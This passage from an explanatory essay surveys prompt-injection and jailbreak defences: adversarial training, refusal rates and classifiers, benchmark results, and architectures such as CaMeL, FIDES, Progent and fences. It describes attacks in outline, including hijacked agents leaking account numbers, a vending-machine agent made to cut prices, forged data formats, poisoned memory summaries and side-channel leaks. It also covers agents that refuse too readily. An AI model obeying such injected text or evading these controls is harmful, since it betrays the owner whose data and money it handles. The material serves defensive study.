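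The model can't ignore all low-ranking text. When the owner asks whether the plumber's invoice matches the plumber's website, the assistant has to use the prices on the page but ignore a sentence there that tells it to look up the account number. A user ranks below the developer, but the assistant should normally comply with a user's request for an answer in French, because nothing in the system prompt forbids it. The model learns these distinctions from examples, and an attacker can write text that imitates the markers.

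He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, set out a typical reward for training an agent this way:

reward = *U* × (1 − *A*).

*U* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and *A* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The assistant earns the reward only if it checks the invoice without sending the account number anywhere. If it stops work at the first suspicious sentence, it gets zero, the same as for leaking the number. The developer wants to discourage both failures, but a single score for the whole session doesn't identify which step was the mistake.

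This training needs a supply of attacks, and people write them slowly. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model trained only to attack other models. It performs the maximization in the formula for adversarial training by searching for the text that does the most harm. Training rewarded GPT-Red for causing genuine failures, and rewarded the models it attacked for resisting and finishing their original tasks. Both sides trained at the same time, so GPT-Red had to look for new attacks as its targets improved. Each exercise specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page.

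On a copy of a public competition, GPT-Red found successful attacks on the older GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human participants. It also attacked an AI agent that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order something worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

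OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One family of attacks, which imitated the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions worked on Sol only 0.05 per cent of the time. OpenAI also tested whether the training had made the model less useful and found its ordinary abilities unaffected. This is a strong result, though much of it comes from testing the model against the same attacker used to train it.

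### Jailbreaks, and the classifiers around the model

Ranking instructions helps less against jailbreaks, where the problem is the user's own request. Some jailbreaks disguise a forbidden request, for example as fiction or a series of harmless-looking questions. Others keep up pressure over a long conversation until the model complies. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt suggested in 2023 that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses. Developers train a model both to be helpful and to refuse some requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Refusal training also covers far less text than the model's original training, so the model may understand a request written in a form that its refusal training didn't cover.

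Even without a jailbreak, refusals are not completely reliable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company gave the model 61 malicious programming requests ten times each, without the extra safeguards that users may encounter. Opus 5 refused 89 per cent of the time. It also completed 99.8 per cent of a matching set of sensitive but legitimate security tasks, so it wasn't simply refusing everything.

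Refusal training is improving quickly. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran two more general tests. The first used a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of which came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. In the second, attackers adjusted to Astra's answers over several turns, and Astra passed a series of attempts only if every answer was safe. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, which suggests that it had learned something broader than the attacks in its training.

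Besides relying on refusals, developers run classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that inspect requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The safeguards also blocked some legitimate users, so OpenAI let them retry on a less capable model.

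Anthropic sells one model under two names that differ only in these outer safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to everyone and has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

In June 2026 an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, became the subject of a dispute about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after the model's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" it. Pliny said they had used several AI agents together to write prompts, and had obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. They posted screenshots as evidence, along with what they said was Fable 5's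 hidden system prompt.

Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, which Anthropic called a long-standing limitation of nearly all language models. The classifiers run separately, so overcoming the model's refusals doesn't switch them off. Fable 5 also automatically passes sensitive requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the posted answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

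Both sides may be right. If the screenshots are genuine, Pliny got past the model's refusals, which is a jailbreak in the usual sense. Nothing in SecurityWeek's account shows that Pliny defeated the classifiers, although Anthropic itself judged how harmful the answers were. But Anthropic's defence is awkward for the view that training can solve the problem, because the company was saying, in effect, that its protection against the worst misuse doesn't depend on the trained refusals.

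A classifier is also a trained model, and it can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak but accepts that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests. It chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking.

A new model doesn't necessarily keep its predecessor's resistance, either. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a similar problem in November. The company found that the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted their refusals, a change Mowshowitz describes as a partial remedy.

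### The developers' best evidence

The strongest case for training comes from tests of indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents, and then built a benchmark with several developers, AISI and AISI's American counterpart. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

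Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 1,130 of these attacks, which Gray Swan and its partners had chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker had a 0.2 per cent chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0 per cent chance with fifteen. Against the older Opus 4.8, the chances were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. The Decoder reports a 2.8 per cent chance of success against Claude Fable 5 within fifteen attempts. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on this benchmark.

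The table gives the main results for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The Opus 5 results are with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting.

| Model and test | Attempts per scenario | Added safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios | 1 | None | 0.2% |
| Opus 5, same test | 15 | None | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, programming | 200 | None | At least one in 13 of 40 scenarios |
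| Opus 5, programming | 200 | Check on incoming content | At least one in 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 200 | None | At least one in 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, web browsing | 10 | None | At least one in 11 of 129 |
| Opus 5, web browsing | 10 | Checks on incoming content and outgoing actions | 0 of 129 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% |

The Gray Swan figures are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies, because they used different sets of attacks. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 20.0 per cent of the time within fifteen attempts in Anthropic's test and 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's. Still, both developers made large improvements in a short time.

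The average also doesn't show where the failures are. In the computer test, 0.54 per cent of 2,800 attempts succeeded, which is about 15. All of them were in one of the fourteen scenarios, where the attacker succeeded in about 15 of 200 tries, or 7.5 per cent. An attacker who finds that scenario has much better odds than the average suggests.

This concentration matters because every copy of a model has the same weights, so an attacker can test emails on their own mailbox and then send the one that worked to everybody else. Anthropic warns that a single malicious page can compromise any agent that reads it. But it also describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who gets many tries and optimises directly against the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and may get caught while experimenting.

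The Decoder considers the absence of successful attacks in the browsing test very important, partly because OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. The result is impressive, but zero failures in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 per cent. It also depended on safeguards as well as training. One safeguard flagged suspicious content before the model acted on it, and another blocked dangerous tool calls. Without them, an attack got through in 11 scenarios.

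The same test shows that resistance can carry over poorly from one setting to another. Claude Mythos 5 was among the best models on the Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate of 2.6 per cent within fifteen attempts. In the browsing test without safeguards, attackers succeeded against it in 71 of 129 scenarios.

OpenAI's results are similar. OpenAI found that resistance to its own automated attacks rose from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 per cent for Astra, which made failures about eighteen times rarer. On Gray Swan's attacks, the rate of success within fifteen attempts fell from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, only about a threefold improvement. The two tests count failures differently, but we would expect a gap in this direction if training helps most against attacks like those used in training.

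OpenAI also showed models a simulated message board full of instructions to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had introduced in July as its most robust model against prompt injection, followed the instructions 52 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52 per cent figure doesn't measure how often it occurs in normal use. Someone who believes in training could reasonably consider this a success, since the next model had lost the weakness within months, but a sceptic would point out that Sol was already in public use.

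### When more attacks make a weaker defence

In November 2026 He and colleagues published evidence that training a model on a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence than training it on a smaller one, even if training works best against familiar attacks.

They used two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights. PISmith hijacked the model in 68.75 per cent of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, using the kind of reward described earlier, and tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three attack methods that neither copy had been trained on. Two of those methods could revise an attack about 250 times per task.

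At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 27.5 per cent for the other copy. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, gives the counts as 19 tasks and 11. He and his colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, and training on the larger collection gave worse results in three of the four cases.

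The evidence is weaker than "three of four" suggests. Outside the main comparison, the differences were one or two tasks out of 40, and in one case the larger collection did slightly better. Even a gap of 19 to 11 would arise by chance between two equally good agents about one time in fifteen, on a simple test that treats the two sets of results as independent. The experiment also doesn't show that training made the model more vulnerable. Zorz explains that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on all of them against the untrained Qwen3-4B. Even the worse of the two trained copies resisted stronger attacks on more than half of these tasks.

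The explanation seems more important than the exact numbers. An attack program earns the same reward for repeating an old trick as for finding a new one. Once it discovers that it can mislead an agent by, say, claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can use that claim on task after task. Both programs had a feature to encourage variety, but it responded to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had seen their program satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent that trains on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist little besides that trick.

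To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked and grouped the descriptions into a short list of strategies. They then scored how well the list accounted for attacks from a separate source, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a program kept finding new strategies, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the early rounds.

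GPT-Red may suffer less from this problem. PISmith and RL-Hammer attacked a model that never changed, so the same attacks kept working. GPT-Red's targets were learning to resist its attacks, which gave it an incentive to find new ones. However, OpenAI's more modest gains on Gray Swan's attacks suggest that GPT-Red's coverage was still far from complete.

PIPETTE, the system from He and colleagues, gives the attack program extra reward for novelty. The bonus for a successful attack is 1 minus a score for how fully it is explained by known strategies, so a reworded version of a known attack gets almost no bonus. They also changed the defensive training so that the agent gets feedback on individual fragments of its output as well as on the whole session.

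This second change addresses a loss of usefulness that attack success rates don't measure. When agents were trained with one standard method, copying recorded examples of good behaviour, attackers hijacked them in only 12.5 to 20 per cent of tasks. But the second model, Llama-3.1-8B, then completed only about 16 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 40 per cent. An agent that gives up whenever it meets a suspicious sentence is hard to hijack but of little use to its owner. With PIPETTE, Qwen3-4B completed 65 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 per cent before training.

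Ready-made attacks worked on PIPETTE's small models less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who could rewrite their attacks over about 250 tries hijacked as many as 4 of the 40 tasks.

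## The view that models will be deceived and systems must limit the damage

Even the best-trained models in these experiments sometimes followed an attacker's instructions. Some engineers expect this to continue, so they try to design the software around the model to limit the harm when it happens.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued for this approach in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He thinks many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because it looks like SQL injection, which they know how to prevent.

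Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name. A careless programmer has the site insert whatever a visitor types into a database command and send the result to the database as a single piece of text. Quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. A visitor who types a quotation mark can therefore end the name early, and the database will treat the rest of their text as part of the command.

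A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the command with a blank in place of the name, and the database interprets the command before the visitor's text fills the blank. The database can then only compare that text with the names on file. Nobody needs to recognise a malicious name, because no name can change the command.

A developer can try to copy these steps with a language model, and can easily mark the email as data. But the model reads its input as a series of tokens, which are short fragments of text, and the marks are just more tokens. The model also has no separate stage for settling its instructions before it reads the email. The same weights process the system prompt, the owner's question and the email, and any of these texts can affect the next token. A database can use SQL's strict grammar to tell a command from a value, but Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026),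 in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that ordinary language has no such grammar.

The assistant also has to interpret the invoice to answer the owner's question about it, whereas the database never has to interpret the customer's name. The developer therefore can't completely prevent the email's text from affecting the assistant.

David C concludes that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. Detecting malicious text, marking untrusted content and training models to rank instructions may all help, but they are attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it.

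This argument explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will resist, but not how often a model will fail. Recent training results suggest that failures can become quite rare. A defender of training could add that people have no separate channel for instructions either, yet most office workers don't send money just because someone asks. Much of the disagreement is about whether rare failures are acceptable when an attacker can keep trying and every copy of the model has the same weaknesses.

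David C's post advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls what the model reads can use every tool the model can. It recommends a simple rule from an online discussion: when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger may not open the owner's private file, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to open it either. Ordinary code has to enforce this. A filter for known malicious phrases is a poor substitute because an attacker can reword a sentence endlessly. The post also recommends logging tool calls, since attackers usually need practice and their failed attempts may expose them.

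Websites came to depend on databases before most of them had adopted the fix for SQL injection, and attacks peaked around 2010. David C worries that firms are repeating this pattern by adding language models to most of their applications.

### Two models, only one of which has tools

Simon Willison, a programmer who had named prompt injection in 2022, proposed an early design of this kind in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). It divides the assistant's work between two models. The privileged model takes the owner's requests and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes material between them.

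When the owner asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then asks for a summary of VAR1, which the quarantined model writes. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and shows it to the owner. The privileged model directs the whole task without reading the email.

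A malicious email that completely takes over the quarantined model still cannot call a tool, but it can make the summary false or persuade the owner to copy private data into an attacker's website. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would defeat its protection.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then carries out the owner's plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

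### The plumber's invoice in CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL to deal with this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model turns the owner's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before the system reads anything untrusted. A custom interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it.

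If the owner asks whether the plumber's invoice matches the prices on the plumber's website, the program might look roughly like this:

```
invoice = find_email(sender=plumber)
billed  = ask_quarantined("List the prices", invoice)
page    = fetch(plumber_website)
listed  = ask_quarantined("List the prices", page)
show_owner(billed, listed)
```

Suppose the invoice email contains the attack from earlier, which tells the model to look up the owner's account number and fetch a web address containing it. The quarantined model reads this in the second line and may well try to follow it. But it has no tools, and no line of the program opens the file with the account number. The quarantined model can only return a bad answer, which the interpreter stores as `billed`. The owner might see the wrong prices, but the account number does not leak.

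This is much like a parameterised query applied to the whole assistant. The privileged model fixes the commands first, and the stranger's text can only supply values for them.

The interpreter's records matter when the task does need the account number. Suppose the plumber owes the owner a refund, and the owner asks the assistant to reply to the latest email about it with the account number. The program has to open the private file and send its contents to an address that the quarantined model finds in the email. If a stranger wrote that email, the address may be the stranger's. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from an untrusted email and that the account number is private. Before it calls the sending tool, it checks a policy, which might require a recipient the owner already trusts. A stranger's address would fail that check, so the interpreter would block the message or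 ask the owner. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes these policies as ordinary Python functions that the interpreter evaluates whenever the plan calls a tool.

CaMeL is fairly expensive to run. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. It completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for the undefended agent, and no injection of the kind it was meant to stop succeeded.

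A loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable for an assistant that handles bank details, but perhaps too large for one that sorts newsletters. Writing and maintaining the policies may be a bigger obstacle. If the policies are too strict, the assistant keeps asking for permission, and people start approving everything. Willison is uneasy about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies, but he considers CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't depend on adding more AI. He argues that a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers look for the other 1 per cent.

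Separating the two models also benefits privacy. The privileged model never receives the mail, so neither does the company that runs it. The quarantined model has an easier job, so it could be a small model on the owner's computer.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL fixes its plan at the start, which is awkward when the next step depends on what the assistant finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model plan as it goes.

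FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other can record who is allowed to read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label. If the owner and the bank may read the account number, and the owner and the plumber may read the invoice, then only the owner may read a text based on both:

{owner, bank} ∩ {owner, plumber} = {owner}.

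Anything made partly from untrusted data is labeled untrusted. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the data's labels against a policy. A typical policy allows a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it, and a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

Applied naively, these rules would make an assistant almost useless, because once the model read one untrusted email, every later decision in that conversation would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data in variables, much as Willison's controller does, while letting the model see trusted data.

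Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on the text hidden from it. Suppose the owner wants a calendar entry if any of the latest emails contains a meeting request. The planning model can have a quarantined model read the emails and answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and time into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can make the answer wrong or invent a meeting, but can't send the planning model a new instruction through a single yes or no.

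Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Against the undefended agent, 152 attacks succeeded, and none succeeded when FIDES ran with its policy checks on. When FIDES ran without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding the data was not enough by itself. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each version completed when not under attack.

| Type of task | No defence | Policy checks only | FIDES, with checks |
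|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data restored much of the performance lost to the checks, except on travel tasks. There, many tools could already run safely on untrusted data, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks, and a current model would probably do better. But Costa and colleagues found that most failures with GPT-4o happened because the policy was working as intended, and a more capable model wouldn't prevent those.

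### Rules for each tool call

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent, but *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and puts a checker between it and its tools. The checker has a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and by default blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their example, the owner asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model reads the request and writes the first rule, which allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails in a Slack message, so the model then proposes rules that allow the agent to read mail and send Slack messages. After the agent looks up the owner's Slack name, the model narrows the messaging rule to that one recipient.

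An attacker might deceive the model that writes the rules, so Progent uses a solver, a program that settles precise logical questions, to compare each new set of rules with the old one. If the new set allows no additional calls, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. For example, a malicious email might tell the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the rule-writing model is deceived and proposes a rule allowing this, the solver detects that the new rules allow more than the old ones, and the owner can refuse them.

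On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance and get one try per scenario, so this is a weaker test than the ones with hundreds of attempts. But Shi and colleagues also approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless owner, which made the test harder. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of the updates were expansions, which suggests that reviewing wouldn't take much work. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the remaining attacks there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones.

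Progent also helped models that were already hard to deceive. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it. Developers can therefore benefit from both training the model to resist deception and restricting its tool calls. But Progent can't stop an attack that only changes what the agent tells its owner, because the agent makes no forbidden tool call.

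Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, and they point out that most published figures for these designs come from fixed attacks.

### What a fence can guarantee

A benchmark can't show that no attack will ever work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a result of that kind for a simple defence called a fence, which withdraws an agent's tools when the agent first reads untrusted content.

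Dongol's first example applies it to the attack on the account number. Alice's agent looks up the number, reads the attacker's email and shows her a summary. With a fence, a reference monitor withdraws the fetching tool as the agent reads the email, so the fetch fails. Alice still gets her summary because the task doesn't require web access.

Defining a leak is harder than it looks, because a useful assistant discloses some things on purpose. If Alice has told hers to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker can get the calendar by requesting one. Dongol therefore compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. Let *A*(*s*, *m*) be what the attacker sees when Alice's secret is *s* and the attacker's email is *m*, and let *R*(*s*, *m*) be what they would see from the reference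 agent. Slightly simplified, the real agent is relatively secure if, for any two secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂,

*A*(*s*₁, *m*) ≠ *A*(*s*₂, *m*) for some email *m* implies *R*(*s*₁, *m*′) ≠ *R*(*s*₂, *m*′) for some email *m*′.

An injection that gets the calendar doesn't violate this, because an honest meeting request would have got it too, but one that gets Alice's password reset code does, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

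The fence theorem is that the agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if at the first untrusted read the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call and never restores any of them. The proof compares two agents, which differ only when the real one makes a call that an attacker asked for. It can't do that before it has read something untrusted, and afterwards the monitor refuses every such call. The attacker can't see refused calls, so the two agents look the same from outside. The proof assistant Isabelle has checked the full proof.

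The doubtful part is whether a real product meets the assumptions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. This rules out the many agents whose model chooses each step as it goes.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read passes through the monitor.
- The attacker can't write to the sources that the system trusts, and learns nothing from a refused call, for instance through an error message.
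- Each injection makes a single tool call. The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it can't decide whether to act by looking at the secret or at the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.
- The task eventually ends. For an agent that runs indefinitely, Dongol needs the further condition that the model doesn't go on obeying injections forever.

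The definition also has a loophole. Suppose an agent's job is to tell people whether they have guessed a secret correctly. An attacker can already tell any two secrets apart by guessing one of them, so an injection that reveals the whole secret doesn't count as a new leak. Dongol gives a stricter definition that closes the loophole, and the fence also satisfies it.

For the fence to work, the monitor must withdraw the sending tool before the email reaches the model. If the tool is still available after the agent has read the email and looked up the account number, the model can obey the email and send the number. Withdrawing the tool between the email and the lookup would protect the account number, but the agent may remember other private data from an earlier session, which the model can send as soon as it has read the email.

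A fence makes some tasks impossible, because many assistants have to send something after reading their owner's mail. The system can instead ask the owner to approve the message, but the protection depends on exactly what the approval covers. Suppose Alice approves a reply and the monitor treats this as permission to use the sending tool once. If the model obeys an injection after she approves but before the reply goes out, it can use her permission to send private data. The monitor then blocks her reply because the permission has already been used.

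If Alice approves the exact message, the monitor blocks anything else, and an injection can at most send her own reply early. An attacker who can measure timing can still learn whether the private data the injection tried to send is identical to the reply, because the reply goes out early only if they match.

Relative security also doesn't measure usefulness, since a monitor that refuses every call is perfectly secure by this definition. Designers can sometimes keep a task possible by reordering its steps. If the owner supplies the address of the plumber's website, the assistant can request the page before it reads anything from outside, and then compare it with the invoice. If the address appears only in the invoice, the assistant has to read the invoice first, and is then blocked from fetching the page.

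### False data and wrong labels

An attacker can deceive a model without giving it an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that lead a model to mistake untrusted text for trusted data. In an email, for example, the mail service supplies the sender's address and the attacker writes only the body. But if part of the body imitates the format in which the agent receives emails, the model may treat it as a second email from someone the owner trusts. Language models often accept an imperfect imitation that a database would reject.

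Choi and colleagues compared false data with ordinary injected instructions. Against the strongest agent defences they tested, instructions worked at most 0.7 per cent of the time, while false data worked up to 50 per cent. They also got coding agents to run harmful commands by making a stranger's comment appear to come from a project's maintainer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports.

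Labels that mark data as untrusted should help if ordinary code keeps them outside the model, because the body of an email then stays marked as untrusted even if the model misreads it. But the labels don't make the data correct. A quarantined model can still return the wrong price or sender, and the system will use that answer if its plan allows it.

The labels can also be wrong from the start. Most of these designs trust whatever the owner types, so an owner who pastes in a paragraph from a web page accidentally makes it trusted. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES also trusts data that a developer forgets to label, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Dongol warns that designers can't treat a calendar as trusted if it accepts invitations from outsiders, even though it looks like the owner's own data.

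### Side channels

An attacker can learn private information from the actions a system takes as well as from the data it sends. Dongol describes a plan in which the system asks the quarantined model a question, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Neither digit is secret, so both pass a check on the labels. But if an injection makes the answer depend on the owner's private notes, each digit reveals something about them. Twenty-seven such answers would be enough to identify an eight-digit account number, since they can distinguish 2²⁷ (about 134 million) values and the number has only 100 million.

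CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to stop this, which also labels values according to the decisions behind them. Costa and colleagues chose to leave the gap open in FIDES. Closing it completely would more or less mean that once an agent had read anything secret, it could no longer use any tool whose effects an outsider could see.

### Stored memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions or summarise long conversations to save space. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or malicious text into these stored records so that it affects the agent later, when the system may no longer have a record of who wrote it. Restrictions that end with a session give no protection if the attacker's text is still in the agent's memory when the next session begins. Dongol's rule for restoring tools therefore requires a new session that retains nothing from untrusted content.

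Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found a version of this problem in ordinary summaries. When a conversation gets too long, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex have a model summarise the earlier part. In all 1,108 automatic summaries recorded, the software inserted the summary as if it were a message from the user. Progent bases its rules on the user's latest message, so it can treat an attacker's words in such a summary as the user's.

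In one test, the user named the account that should receive the rent, and an attacker's notice, which contained no instruction, gave a different account. After the conversation was summarised, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent's rules allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases when it derived them from the summary, and in none when it derived them from the user's own words. The researchers had changed Progent to write new rules for each request because they thought a long-running agent would need this. The agent completed only 12 per cent of later tasks when the original rules were kept throughout, compared with 68 per cent when Progent wrote new ones for each request.

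The models that wrote the summaries were good at flagging injected instructions but rarely flagged false data. Fei and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable. If a forged notice looks exactly like a genuine one, a program that receives only the text must treat the two alike. Their solution keeps an authenticated copy of everything the user has typed. The agent still reads the summary, but Progent gets only the user's own words. In 40 attacked sessions with this change, no attacker's action succeeded.

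### Tasks that have to act on what they read

People often want an assistant to do what an email or file says, such as pay a bill or work through a colleague's to-do list. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks are like this, which is why FIDES blocked so many of them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that keeping the planning model away from untrusted content can't work when that content specifies the steps. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs deliberately stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks in exchange for security.

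Defences like Progent can reduce task completion much more than results on AgentDojo suggest. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way. An agent using GPT-4o-mini, a small model, completed 46.7 per cent of the tasks undefended and 6.7 per cent with Progent.

Their own system, ROPE, completed 36.7 per cent with an attack success rate of 0.3 per cent. It relies on older security mechanisms that show where a message came from. If the owner says to follow Alice's email, a model given only this request determines which values Alice may supply, such as the recipient of a payment. Code then checks that the recipient appears in an email from Alice's authenticated address. A stranger claiming to be Alice fails this check, but an attacker who has taken over her email account would presumably pass it. ROPE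 also can't establish whether an invoice from an unfamiliar plumber is honest.

Software engineering is harder still, because an agent that fixes bugs has to read reports from strangers and keep changing its plan as it tests the program. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to read the untrusted report and another to change the code. The first may pass the second only short hints about what to do next. Longer hints make the second agent more useful but give an attacker more opportunity to manipulate it.

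Hu and colleagues chose short hints because they had observed that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts. Twin Agent therefore depends partly on the model's resistance to attack, and a short attack that worked on the second agent could get through unless a detector caught it.

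## The view that some uses should not be built yet

Twin Agent accepts a small risk so that a coding agent can work from a stranger's bug report. In some jobs even a small risk may be too much. If nobody can remove a weakness or reliably limit how often it causes a failure, and one failure would do intolerable harm, the secure choice is to keep the model out of that job. The NCSC allows for this conclusion, and others have argued for it more forcefully.

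Suppose an agent saves a company $50,000 a year and one successful attack would cost $100 million. The agent is worth having only if the chance of a successful attack in a year is below 1 in 2,000. If attackers make a hundred independent attempts a year, each attempt's chance of success must be below about 1 in 200,000. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the company would need about 600,000 test attacks with no successes, and those attacks would have to resemble whatever real attackers try later. Anthropic's encouraging browsing test had 1,290 attempts, ten for each of 129 scenarios.

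If a successful attack instead costs $10,000, the company could expect one every year and still come out well ahead.

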